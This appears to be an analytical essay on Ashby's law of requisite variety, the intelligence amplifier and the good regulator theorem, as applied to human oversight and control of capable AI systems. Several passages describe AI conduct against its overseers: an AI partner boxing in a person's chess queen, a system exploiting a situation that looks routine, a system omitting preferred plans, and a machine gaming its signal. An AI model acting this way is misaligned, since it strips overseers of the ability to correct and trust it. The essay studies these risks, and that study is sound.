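Most alignment writers who use the law of requisite variety argue from it that people will be unable to oversee very capable AI systems. The law supports this only if the situations that need different responses outnumber the responses the overseers have. None of these writers has shown that this is the case, though some come closer than others.

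### Putting enough variety into an AI system's goals

Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), write that nobody can list in advance what a machine should do in every situation if its environment is unpredictable. They also consider the alternative of telling the machine what people want and letting it choose its own actions. In 2019, Kester and Aliman used Ashby's law to ask how much variety such a statement of goals would need.

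The statement usually takes the form of a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome so that the machine can pick the action that scores best. Yampolskiy quotes Aliman and colleagues as holding that a utility function must be "a model of human ethical intuitions" to avoid violating the intuitions of most people in a society. Here the AI system is the regulator, the situations it meets are the disturbances, and the acceptable outcomes are the ones that most people's intuitions allow.

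This is sensible, within limits. Suppose a cleaning robot's utility function scores only how much paper is left on the floor. Throwing away an old newspaper and throwing away a child's drawing get the same score, so the robot has no reason to treat them differently, however many movements its arm can make. The function has to score the two actions differently for the robot to distinguish between them.

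As with the thermostat, enough variety is only a minimum requirement. A function that assigned high value to newspapers and low value to drawings would distinguish between them and still get both wrong. The minimum also depends on how many moral distinctions people draw, which may be far fewer than the number of situations. For example, one rule against reading other people's letters covers every letter. Aliman and Kester ask what people have to put into a machine, or what it has to learn from them, which is a separate question from whether people could then supervise it.

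### The case that AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applies the law to supervision. He argues that nobody can be completely certain of keeping an advanced AI system both safe and under control. Much of his paper collects impossibility results from other fields, such as voting theory and software testing, mostly as direct quotations. He admits that this forces him to cherry-pick and urges readers to consult the originals. The part on control theory quotes three long passages from Ashby's 1958 paper on complex systems. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

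Yampolskiy's case fits best with Ashby's argument that regulation by error can never be perfect. Yampolskiy sets his standard for safety at 100% and writes that where human extinction is possible there is "no such thing as partial safety". If overseers learned that an AI system was dangerous only from the damage it did, Ashby's argument would apply to them, and the first error might cause human extinction.

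But overseers can read a plan before the system carries it out, or try the system in a simulation, so they don't have to wait for damage. This makes them more like the thermostat with an outdoor sensor. The passage on error doesn't address the serious question of whether inspection would reveal enough about a system more intelligent than its inspectors.

In another passage, Ashby says that a person's intelligence, meaning their power to select right answers from wrong ones, cannot exceed their capacity as a channel. This does limit overseers, who can make only so many choices in an hour. But to show that the limit is too low, one would need to know how many choices oversight requires.

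The remaining passage is odd in a case for uncontrollability, because in it Ashby denies that his emphasis on limits is "merely depressing". He compares his law to the conservation of energy, which ruled out perpetual motion and was of great value to engineers, and he hopes that his law will lead scientists to new strategies for complex systems.

Yampolskiy then adds his own argument, based on the good regulator theorem and requisite variety. He reasons that a superintelligence would face almost endless possibilities in the real world, so it would need to be able to create new knowledge to have the variety that safety requires. He concludes that nobody could control such a system, because limiting its creative outputs would also take away the variety it needs.

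In the first half of this argument, the AI system is the regulator and the disturbances come from the world, while in the second half, people are the regulators and the AI system's outputs are the disturbances. The law connects the two halves only if people need a separate response to each output that the system needs for dealing with the world.

But a machine can have great variety within one kind of activity and still be strictly limited in the kinds of activity it can do. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can show ten billion different whole numbers, and it needs them because different sums have different answers. Yet its owner can easily keep it to arithmetic. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that a superintelligence would be much harder to confine than a calculator, since it might do harm with words alone. That may well be true, but Ashby's law gives no evidence for it.

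One of Yampolskiy's own examples suggests how overseers might manage with few responses. A passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!" Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Because the second car deals with the traffic itself, one short command is enough for many situations. Yampolskiy rejects implicit control as a compromise that guarantees neither safety nor control. He objects that people might not be able to trust the car's judgement, which is a different problem from the passenger having too few commands.

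He also says that solving the control problem would imply that several established results are wrong. It wouldn't imply that Ashby's law, at least, is wrong. A working method of oversight would show that overseers needed fewer different responses than pessimists had expected, just as Ashby's butler needed only two drinks for three guests.

### Remote controls and correction channels

Alignment researchers have also discussed the law on their forums, where the arguments are shorter and sometimes more exact. One essay describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner has four rooms to clean. Its remote control has one button, which sends it to the living room. The manufacturer replaces this remote with a two-button version, then a three-button one. The owner can reject the three-button remote without trying it, because it has fewer buttons than there are rooms. Pressing buttons in sequence would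 let the owner name more rooms, but the number would still be limited if sequences had a maximum length.

The essay then defines requisite variety formally. It classes each combination of a disturbance and a possible action as acceptable or unacceptable. The requisite variety of the disturbances is the size of the smallest set of actions that contains an acceptable response to each of them. By this definition, the butler's three guests have a requisite variety of two, and the three kinds of weather outside the heated living room have a requisite variety of three.

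This is better than the usual slogans because it allows for disturbances that share a response and for a range of acceptable outcomes. It also works for any table, so it doesn't need Ashby's condition that no outcome appear twice in a column. But it makes the law true by definition, since "minimum" means the number of responses below which a regulator fails. All the difficulty is then in finding that minimum. The definition also assumes that the regulator knows which disturbance has occurred, whereas an owner with four buttons may not know which room is dirty and so can't tell which button to press.

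The essay then imagines people monitoring an artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. It generously assumes that the system is completely truthful and always recognises a potential problem. The system asks people whenever it is unsure. The questions might come faster than people can answer them, or people might enhance their own minds to keep up. The number of important questions might also stay about the same as the system grows, which would be extremely lucky, according to the essay. Or people might convey everything relevant about their values in a finite message, after which the system would need no more guidance. These futures differ mainly in how fast the number of required responses grows compared with people's ability to supply them. Ashby's law applies equally in all of them, so we can't use it to predict which one will happen.

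A forum essay from November 2024 describes a game of chess in which an AI system plays White while a person and another AI system share Black. The person may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. The AI partner makes all the other moves. If the person has told it to put winning above everything else, it may box in the queen so that the person, as the weaker player, can do less damage. The essay cites Ashby's law in a single sentence, as suggesting fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems.

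A commenter asked how that followed. The commenter understood the law to set a minimum number of outcomes, given the number of moves on each side. They suggested that the essay's author might have meant that the person was the regulator and the AI system was the disturber, with more moves available to it. If so, they wanted to know how capability related to variety.

A more capable opponent need not have more moves. In chess, a grandmaster and a beginner have the same twenty legal opening moves, but the grandmaster is better at choosing among them. Outside chess, a more capable opponent often does have more options, since a system that can write software can do things that a system without that skill cannot. But under Ashby's law, a new option matters only if it calls for a new response.

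The author replied with the channel form of the law from Ashby's textbook, where Ashby wrote that a species survives by blocking the flow of variety to its genes. The author imagined a world full of advanced AI systems that disturb something comparable in human thought. People would then need a correction channel with enough capacity to protect it. This version makes clear who the regulator is. It also measures the rate of information instead of counting moves, which suits the subject better because people read and decide slowly. The author didn't say how much of what the AI systems do would need correcting, so the commenter's question about capability remains unanswered.

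In the chess game, the partner can reduce the person's choices, a possibility that Ashby's scheme leaves out. On an open board a queen can reach at most 27 squares. With the option to pass, the person has 28 choices, or about 4.8 bits, on one turn in six. If the partner boxes the queen in completely, the person can only pass and contributes nothing, although the rules are the same as before. In Ashby's game the disturber picks a row of the table but can't remove any of the columns the regulator chooses from. A capable AI system might be able to narrow its overseers' choices, and then a count of the responses they have today would overstate what they will have when they need them.

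### Variety as one condition among four

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use the law more modestly. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can be in control without commanding any AI system. They can also lose control even if no AI system gains it. The regulator may be one person, a company or all of humanity, and a disturbance is anything in the environment that hinders the regulator's goals.

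Such a regulator needs four things: requisite variety, the ability to set and revise its goals, parts whose goals agree sufficiently with its own, and a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Chin and colleagues think absolute control is impossible, partly because no system has enough variety for every possible disturbance, but they don't think it is necessary either. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls a flock without directing each sheep.

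Alignment writers state Ashby's law in two ways that are not equivalent. One requires a system's variety to at least match that of its environment, which would rule out a thermostat with three settings because weather varies endlessly. The other requires the system to have an appropriate action for any plausible state of the environment, and the same action can serve for many states. This version is much closer to what Ashby proved.

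Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will actually do. A heater that its owner has set never to run at full power has more intrinsic variety than effective variety. They hold that Ashby's law concerns effective variety.

The distinction helps to explain another of their examples. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank". Many people took the slogan as mockery of the country's democracy movement, and the company dismissed its chief executive. A generative AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

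Chin and colleagues discuss this mainly as a failure of goal alignment. In Ashby's terms, it was a blocked channel. The reviewers needed only to say no to stop the campaign, and presumably each of them could have, but they lacked information about what they were approving. More reviewers, or more elaborate options on the approval form, would not have supplied that information.

Chin and colleagues sometimes confuse power with variety. They say that a heating system too weak to warm a room in a blizzard lacks requisite variety, but Ashby's variety is the number of settings, whatever their strength. If the living-room heater lost its high setting, adding a setting halfway between "off" and "low" would restore its variety to three, but the room would still be too cold on a frosty night with the window open.

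People overseeing an AI system can lack power or variety, and the two shortages call for different remedies. Overseers who can give a thousand precise orders but can't make the system obey any of them lack power, and more orders won't help. If they have only a reliable off switch, they have power but very little variety, because they can only stop the system or let it run.

Chin and colleagues are closer to Ashby when they discuss time. A security guard who passes an entrance every three minutes may leave an intruder two and a half minutes to break in unseen. A defence system that can shoot down any one missile may fail against a thousand at once. Ashby measured a channel's capacity over a period such as a second or a day, so these cases do fall under his law. Similarly, an overseer who could judge any single action by an AI system may be unable to judge ten thousand in an hour.

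Their example of human oversight is a person watching over an assembly process too complex for them. Overwhelmed, the person does nothing, and so is effectively no longer part of the process. Whether the law makes this inevitable depends on the overseer's task. If every fault needs its own repair, one person may well have too few responses. If the person only has to stop the line and call an engineer when there is a fault, two responses are enough, provided the person can recognise a fault.

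AI systems can also make the environment harder to regulate. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts, where fake evidence has become easy to produce but is still hard to check. They also describe how AI-generated papers have overwhelmed the moderators of scientific archives. One archive responded by accepting review articles and position papers in computer science only if they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. The rule sorts thousands of different papers into two types, so moderators no longer need to judge each one on its merits. It also turns away good papers that nobody has reviewed yet.

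Sorting cases by type is risky because an unusual case may matter more than its frequency suggests. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. According to Chin and colleagues, service then deteriorated badly, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. A system with responses for common questions can do well on average and still have no suitable response for rare ones.

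Chin and colleagues also see a trade-off between variety and alignment. A delivery company that gives its drivers more discretion helps them cope with closed roads but also gives them more ways to act against its interests. Yampolskiy had seen a similar tension and concluded that control was impossible. Most delivery companies, however, can still do their work despite the trade-off, by deciding how much discretion to allow.

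### An inequality for company agents

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the law to companies that run large numbers of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human intervention. They make the boldest claim of all, that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Their reasoning is that the variety of the agents' behaviour grows rapidly with the number of agents and the tools they can use, while a person's variety is fixed. They express the requirement for oversight as

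H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once one knows what the overseer is doing.

As printed, the inequality can't show that anyone's oversight fails, because every possible overseer satisfies it. The right side is the mutual information between agents and overseer, which equals H(O) − H(O|A), so it can't exceed H(O). Even an overseer who is asleep meets the requirement. H(O) is then zero, and because watching the sleeper reveals nothing about the agents, H(A|O) equals H(A), which reduces the inequality to 0 ≥ 0. Ashby's inequality included the variety of the outcomes, so it could express how much variation a poor regulator leaves, but this one omits that term.

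A second inequality from Telukunta and colleagues is a real test, because a company can fail it:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents.

Here G is the gain from tools that help the overseers, such as automatic sorting of alerts, summaries, and rules that pass only exceptions on to a person. The inequality has to hold at the busiest moment rather than on average, and a company that fails this test should not deploy the agents. Telukunta and colleagues warn that companies that automate deployment will find the test harder to pass over time, because the possible interactions grow faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among ten agents to 4,950 among a hundred.

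To use the test, a company has to put a number on V_agents, and that number depends on what the company counts. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical failure in which one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records that conclusion where other agents can read it. Those agents then lock accounts and quarantine devices, and the human staff receive thousands of tickets, each plausible on its own.

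If the company counts tickets, the staff need thousands of responses and can't keep up. But the tickets all have one cause, and a person who recognised it could correct the record and order the agents to undo the lockouts. The agents' behaviour is the same whether the company counts tickets or causes. A good summary helps by reducing the number of things the staff have to tell apart, and the company has to know that number before it can calculate how much help the staff need.

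### How many distinctions do people have to act on?

The general argument that oversight must fail has the same ambiguity. For example, suppose an AI system can face 2^20 (1,048,576) equally likely situations. For each one, an overseer can send it 10 bits of instruction, enough to choose among 1,024 orders.

If every situation needs its own response, the law implies that at least 20 − 10 = 10 bits of variety must remain in the outcomes, which means at least 1,024 different outcomes where the overseer wanted one. Each order can produce the wanted outcome in at most one situation, so even a perfect overseer with 1,024 orders succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts, and training or good management cannot improve that rate.

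Now suppose that the situations fall into 1,024 types of 1,024 situations each, and that only the type affects the outcome. Ashby's extension applies, as it did to the clock and its three bells. Here log k is 10 bits, so the minimum falls to 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. The same overseer, still with 10 bits, can succeed every time if the right orders are among the 1,024 and the overseer knows which type has come up.

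| Types that need different responses | Bits to identify the type | Least variety left by a 10-bit overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 10 bits |
| 32,768 | 15 | 5 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1 | 0 bits |

The AI system faces over a million situations in every row, so comparing its variety with the overseer's would give the same discouraging answer each time. Greater capability alone doesn't determine whether oversight works either. If the system learns to handle a thousand times as many situations and they still fall into 1,024 types, 10 bits are still enough. But if the number of types doubles every year, the overseer falls another bit behind each year and eventually fails.

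The law therefore rules out some plans for human oversight, such as having one person rule individually on every action by a large group of agents when each action needs a different ruling, but it does not show that oversight must fail. The law also does not determine how many distinctions people must act on, and much of the disagreement about oversight is about that number. Settling it requires finding out which situations lead to different results and deciding, as a matter of values, which of those differences to ignore.

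Having enough variety to satisfy Ashby's law wouldn't show that oversight works, either. In the game about flawed computer programs that Engels and colleagues used, Guard needs only two responses, so it never lacks variety. It can still lose, because working out which response is right may take more skill than it has. Ashby's law covers how many distinctions a regulator has to make, but not how hard they are. A person who reviews the work of a more capable AI system may need only to answer "approve" or "reject" but have no reliable way to choose between them.

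The grouping into types also has to work when the AI system would gain from its failure. Suppose one of the million situations looks like a routine type but would be disastrous under the routine order. If situations arise at random, the overseer will rarely meet that one, and thousands of successes will look reassuring. But a system that would gain from the disaster can bring the situation about on purpose. Ashby's disturber could likewise choose any row of the table, however rarely that row would come up by chance.

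## Did Ashby think a limited mind could direct something more capable?

Ashby thought a limited mind could direct something more capable than itself, as long as it worked in stages. He argued this in 1956, in the last two chapters of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and in his paper on the intelligence amplifier. Writers who use the law of requisite variety to argue that human oversight must fail tend to leave out this part of his work.

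### Very large systems

Chapter 13 of the textbook is about regulators much smaller than what they regulate, such as an economist trying to prevent a slump or a psychotherapist treating a brain as complicated as his own. Ashby held that the law of requisite variety applies to them too. An economist can handle only a limited amount of information, so he has to choose which parts of the economy to attend to, and reorganising the work won't raise that limit.

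Ashby thought, however, that the real difficulty was the variety of the disturbances, not size. A regulator that can't cope with them can lower its standards or find more capacity, but he was more interested in a third option, discovering that the disturbances vary less than they seem to. He called this discovering a constraint. For example, if nobody ever opens the living-room window on a frosty night, one row of the heating table never applies, and the heater doesn't need its high setting.

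He found repetition the most useful constraint. Suppose a laboratory water bath is disturbed 400 times in a year, each time by a draught, a patch of sunlight or a cold flask. These disturbances can come in 3^400 different orders, a variety of about 634 bits. No one could plan for each order separately, but a machine with three rules, one for each kind of disturbance, can deal with all of them.

Ashby added that success over a year must be defined separately from the success of each response. Winning with one of three lottery tickets is a good result, but being acquitted at only one of three murder trials is not. When every disturbance threatens death, a year counts as good only if every response was good.

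### Regulators that build regulators

When disturbances repeat, the person responsible can either respond to each one or build a machine that will. Making a good regulator is itself an act of regulation, so it takes a regulator to make one. Ashby's answer to this circularity was that natural selection had already produced the first regulators. He then claimed that a regulator can build another with a greater capacity than its own, and the rest of his argument depends on this claim.

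In Ashby's best example, twenty men must keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. If they adjust the controls by hand, each man has a hundred rooms to look after, and the weather may change faster than he can get round them. But if the men can get machines and become mechanics, who turn the machines into air-conditioners and maintain them, the twenty may control all two thousand rooms. The control then happens in two stages, because the men look after the machines and the machines regulate the rooms.

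Ashby worked through a smaller case, a water bath whose temperature needs correcting a hundred times a day. Each correction is a choice between warming and cooling, which is one bit of selection, so a year of corrections takes 36,500 bits. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the thermostat does about 36 times as much selection in a year as its maker put in.

This is consistent with the law of requisite variety, under which a regulator can't exceed its own capacity but can get help. Ashby called such help supplementation, and compared the simplest amplifier to a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father lifts them for him. With the thermostat, the help comes mostly from the water, whose temperature reaches the device directly rather than through its owner. Ashby thought a crane's designer should remember that it doesn't really amplify anything, but that its user may as well forget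 this.

He also thought the method already worked in nature. A mammal's genes can't specify how the adult should react to everything it will meet. They build some basic regulators in the young brain, and these develop a much larger regulator as the animal learns from its surroundings.

The argument against oversight looks weaker in this light, because it compares an AI system's variety with a person's as if the person were the whole regulator. If the person has machines that respond to most of the disturbances, those machines are part of the regulator too, and their capacity counts. Telukunta and colleagues allow for this in their test for companies by multiplying the staff's variety by the gain from their tools. But the machines' capacity counts only if they do what the person wants.

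### Problem solving as selection

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby applied the same reasoning to problems that nobody can solve. He thought it useless to wait for a genius to solve society's problems, because intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. The Romans might similarly have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the steam engine transformed heavy work. Ashby estimated that a modern workman commands about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That figure is only rhetorical, since IQ scores rank people against one another and can't sensibly be multiplied.

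Ashby declined to say what intelligence really is. He wrote that we have problems and want answers, and that answers are easy to produce. An equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from a stock of 50, is one of 50^13 possibilities, or about 2^73, so it takes 73 bits to pick it out. If each molecule's turn to the left or right at a collision is recorded as one bit, a cubic centimetre of air produces any given sequence of 73 bits more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who scribbles for long enough will also write true equations, among many false ones. Some mathematical training makes the child "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing the false ones.

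On this view, solving a problem means generating possibilities and selecting the right one. One objection is that a machine can't do more than its designer, because it can select only what the designer made it select. Ashby had addressed a version of this in a 1952 paper on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. In 1956, his answer was again to divide the work into stages. A gardener only chooses the sieve, which then picks out all the stones.

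Ashby's example of a man who needs a plumber shows the arithmetic most clearly. The man knows only two plumbers, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, a selection of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the telephone directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. The man's 1-bit selection has determined the secretary's 15.6-bit selection, and the directory supplied the difference.

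These numbers measure how far someone narrows the possibilities, not how hard it is to narrow them correctly. A child who knows the alphabet could make the secretary's 15.6-bit selection, whereas finding the best of 32 legal moves in a chess position takes only 5 bits and may be too hard for a master. Because the measure counts easy and difficult bits equally, Ashby makes a stronger case that selection can be amplified than that intelligence can.

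### A machine that stops when the conditions hold

In Ashby's main example, a designer wants a form of social organisation that will remain stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. The designer can state these conditions but has no idea how to bring them about.

The machine has two connections to society. One carries a signal showing whether the conditions hold, and the other lets the machine change how society works. The designer builds it so that it can come to rest only when the signal is positive. Until then it keeps making changes drawn from a random source, such as a noisy vacuum tube. Once the conditions hold, it blocks the random source and leaves society as it is.

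Suppose, as an invented example, that society could be organised in about a trillion (2^40) ways, and that about one in a million (2^20) meets the designer's conditions. When the machine stops at one of these, it has made a selection of 20 bits. If the designer chose the conditions from 1,024 possible sets, that was a selection of 10 bits. Leaving aside the work of building the machine, the designer's 10 bits of selection have led to 20 bits of selection by the machine.

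Ashby proved that if the process in such a machine settles, it settles in a state where the signal is positive, because the machine keeps making changes while the signal is negative. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the process will ever settle, or that the signal is true.

### The length of the search

Ashby spent the second half of the paper on how long the machine would take. He imagined a problem with a thousand parts, each of which could be set in a hundred ways, giving 100^1000 = 10^2000 combinations. No machine could try them all, however fast it worked. If it could find the right setting for each part separately, it would need at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which at one a second takes a little over a day. The fastest possible search would halve the remaining possibilities with every test, so it would need log₂ 10^2000 ≈ 6,644 tests, which take less than two hours at the same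 rate.

The actual search time depends on the problem. Ashby expected social and economic systems to divide, at least sometimes, into parts that hardly affect one another, but he admitted that no one had looked into this properly. He also hoped that small changes would usually have small effects, so that a search could move steadily towards a solution. In chess, moving a rook one square can ruin a good position, so he thought the game was a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

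Another way to save time was to search in a model instead of the real world. Adams and Leverrier found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, whereas a search with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. Ashby recommended models for their speed, but with his social machine a more important advantage would be that people would not have to live through the arrangements the machine rejected.

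At the beginning of the paper, Ashby wrote that building could start at once, but he was more cautious by the end. In his summary, he claimed only that it was "not impossible" that the method would succeed with social and economic problems.

### What the designer forgot to ask for

The weakest part of the proposal is the stopping condition. A government could satisfy all three of Ashby's conditions by conscripting the unemployed, confining everyone to their homes, and printing money until £500 was nearly worthless. Ashby would have been appalled, but his machine would stop at this solution because nobody had included personal freedom or the value of money in its conditions.

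Suppose only one in 2^10 of the arrangements that meet the stated conditions also meets the ones the designer cares about but forgot to mention. If the machine is equally likely to stop at any arrangement that passes its test, the chance that the result will satisfy the designer is one in 1,024. The designer wanted 30 bits of selection and the machine has done 20. A faster machine would only reach an unacceptable answer sooner, so the designer has to supply more conditions.

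The signal is another weak point. If the police stop recording violent crimes, the machine may receive the same signal as it would if the crimes had stopped. Ashby ruled this out by requiring the signal to be positive if and only if the conditions hold. That requirement is reasonable for a thermometer, but very demanding when the machine can alter any institution in the country, including the ones that collect the statistics.

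Alignment researchers later studied these failures under other names. Three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are harmful side effects that the designer never mentioned, systems that score well without doing what was wanted, and damage done while a system experiments. Ashby's social machine could have illustrated all three. In one respect it is safer than many later designs, because it stops once things are good enough. A machine built to minimize unemployment would keep going, and might do more harm for ever smaller gains.

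Ashby deliberately set aside the choice of goal. In the textbook he assumed throughout that "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal", and asked only how to achieve it. His account of the amplifier gives good reason to think that people can direct a machine more capable than themselves if they can state what they want and tell whether they have got it. Many alignment researchers doubt that people can do either for the tasks that matter most.

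### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, proposed a measure very like Ashby's in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An optimisation process, in his sense, is anything that steers the world towards outcomes it ranks highly. To measure its power, one counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved and compares them with all the outcomes that were possible:

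optimisation power = log₂ (possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good).

If five of the 50,000 numbers in the telephone directory belong to plumbers at least as good as Green, a process that finds one of the five has a power of log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. Ashby counted the same way, but he sorted outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas Yudkowsky ranked them.

Yudkowsky's post doesn't mention Ashby. Both men knew information theory, and either could have derived the measure from it. Their ideas are still alike, including on amplification. Yudkowsky remarks that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, made a one-time effort, whereas the machine has to optimise every game afresh. Ashby makes the same distinction for a thermostat, counting 1,000 bits for the person who makes it and 36,500 for the device in a year of use.

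Ashby and Yudkowsky disagree about how such a measure relates to intelligence. Ashby suggested that intellectual power might be the same as the power of appropriate selection. By that standard, a thermostat would score surprisingly well. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, which excludes a device that can only heat water.

Two objections from readers of the post also apply to Ashby. One was that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Ashby described a man who protects his equipment from fluctuations in the mains voltage by picking a stabiliser from a catalogue of three. Most of the credit belongs to the engineers, and the man mainly needed money. The other objection was that the measure ignores the number of trials, so a process that takes a million attempts scores the same as one that finds the answer directly. Ashby at least saw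 that this mattered, since he devoted half of his paper to it.

Later alignment writers have worked on the measure but haven't settled on one version. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several, starting with Yudkowsky's, and assumes a default, which is the expected outcome if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Measured against a default, a heater scores low for keeping a room warm in July, because the room would probably be warm anyway.

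A system can score high on Yudkowsky's measure without doing what the person in charge wants, because the measure shows only how effectively the system gets what it ranks highly. Ashby's machine, for example, could do 20 bits of selection in favour of a society that its designer would hate.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* doesn't cite Ashby, though its title might suggest a debt to him. In each round of its method, iterated amplification, a person divides a hard question among copies of an AI system, and the system learns from the combined answers.

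The two schemes share more than a word. In both, a person of ordinary ability makes a few selections and something else makes many more. Both also depend on taking problems apart. Ashby's search through a thousand parts could finish in a day only because the machine could settle each part separately. Similarly, a person can divide a hard question among helpers only if they can work on the pieces more or less independently. The question of whether a bridge will stand divides well, since one helper can work out the load while another looks up the strength of the steel, but the question of whether a novel is any good probably doesn't.

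Ashby's machine checks whether an answer is right by testing each arrangement against a condition. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems on problems for which nobody can write such a test, and they relied on the person to divide the questions and combine the answers sensibly. This may help when someone has forgotten a condition, because the person can notice that a plan involves locking everyone indoors even if nobody thought to forbid it. But a mistake in one round may carry over into the helpers used in the next, and without an outside test, later rounds may build on the mistake instead of exposing it.

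### Mechanics and overseers

Research on scalable oversight often resembles Ashby's example of the two thousand rooms, in which a few people are in charge of machines that do most of the regulating. Neither Bowman and colleagues nor Engels and colleagues cite him. Engels and colleagues study chains of oversight, in which a trusted system supervises a stronger one, which then helps to supervise one stronger still. Ashby also considered chains, and pointed out that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to be regulating the rooms at a third level.

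But a mechanic can test whether the air-conditioner works by reading a thermometer in the room. The reading doesn't depend on how sophisticated the air-conditioner is, and the air-conditioner isn't trying to distort it. An overseer who has to judge a long computer program written by a more capable AI system may have no comparable test. Much of the research on scalable oversight tries to provide such a test, for instance by having a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's work.

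Ashby's gain also creates a risk, because it comes from selection that the person doesn't make. The thermostat's owner supplied 1,000 bits and got 36,500 back, and the rest came harmlessly from the temperature of some water. When the rest comes from an AI system, it consists of decisions that no person has examined. These are the decisions that worry alignment researchers, and their number grows with the amplification.

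An exercise in Ashby's textbook shows how little a supervisor may contribute to a design. If a penny stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, specifying its design takes 15,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 49,800 bits. If the Queen chooses among three finished designs, her choice supplies about 1.6 bits. Her decision is final, but she can choose only from the designs that reach her. A person who approves one of three plans from an AI system is in the same position. If the system has left out every plan the person would have liked, studying the three carefully won't reveal the omission.

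### Traces in alignment writing

Alignment writers have not completely overlooked this side of Ashby. The website of Gwern, an essayist many of them read, hosts a scan of the 1956 paper from a later reprint. In the introduction to the reprint, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the editor describes Ashby's process as very common in artificial intelligence, since anyone who writes a program to choose chess moves has amplified their own selection. The scan suggests that somebody thought the paper worth keeping available, but it doesn't show that alignment writers have used the paper in an argument.

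Yampolskiy does quote a passage on intelligence and channel capacity that contains Ashby's phrase "power of appropriate selection". Ashby uses the same phrase on the last page of the textbook, where he reasons that if selection can be amplified, so can intelligence. Yampolskiy describes the limit, but none of the three passages he quotes explains how Ashby proposed to work around it.

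## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

The good regulator theorem shows that a regulator that performs as well as possible, without needless randomness, always responds the same way to the same state of the system it regulates. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system. Most people expect more of a model, so the paper's title suggests a much stronger result than the one they proved. The proof is short, and the example of the heated living room is enough to check it.

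### The setup

Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome. In the living room, S is the weather, R is the heater setting and Z is the temperature. The state and the response together determine the outcome, so Z = ψ(R, S), where ψ is the table of temperatures. Each state has a known probability.

A regulator is then a list of probabilities p(R|S), the chance of each response R in each state S. A thermostat that always responds to a frosty night with "low" has p(low|frost) = 1. One that picks "low" or "high" with equal chance has p(low|frost) = p(high|frost) = 1/2. Because the probabilities depend on S itself, this definition assumes that the regulator always detects the exact state.

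Conant and Ashby considered three ways to judge a regulator. The first was whether the outcome always falls within a set of good outcomes. For a hunter shooting at a pheasant, these are the events in which the shot hits the bird. The second was whether the outcomes, measured on a numerical scale, have small errors on average. They chose the third, low entropy, because it also works when people can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. In the theorem, a good regulator is therefore one that makes the entropy of Z as small as possible:

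H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂ (1/p(z)).

This average uncertainty about the outcome is zero if the room is always at the same temperature.

### The proof

Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture of two probability distributions has at least as much entropy as the two have on average. It follows that entropy falls whenever probability moves from one outcome to another that was already at least as likely. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, a split of 75% to 25% has 0.81 bits, and a split of 90% to 10% has 0.47 bits. In general, if outcomes a and b have probabilities p_a ≥ p_b, and an amount δ moves from b to a, then

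dH/dδ = log₂ [(p_b − δ)/(p_a + δ)],

which is negative because the fraction is less than one.

Conant and Ashby used this to prove the lemma that all the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. If the lemma were false, then in some state s an optimal regulator would sometimes use a response r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes a response r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. We can label these so that z₁ is at least as likely as z₂ over all states together. Using r₁ slightly more often in state s and r₂ slightly less often, with everything else unchanged, would move probability from z₂ to z₁ and so lower the entropy. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy, so this is a contradiction.

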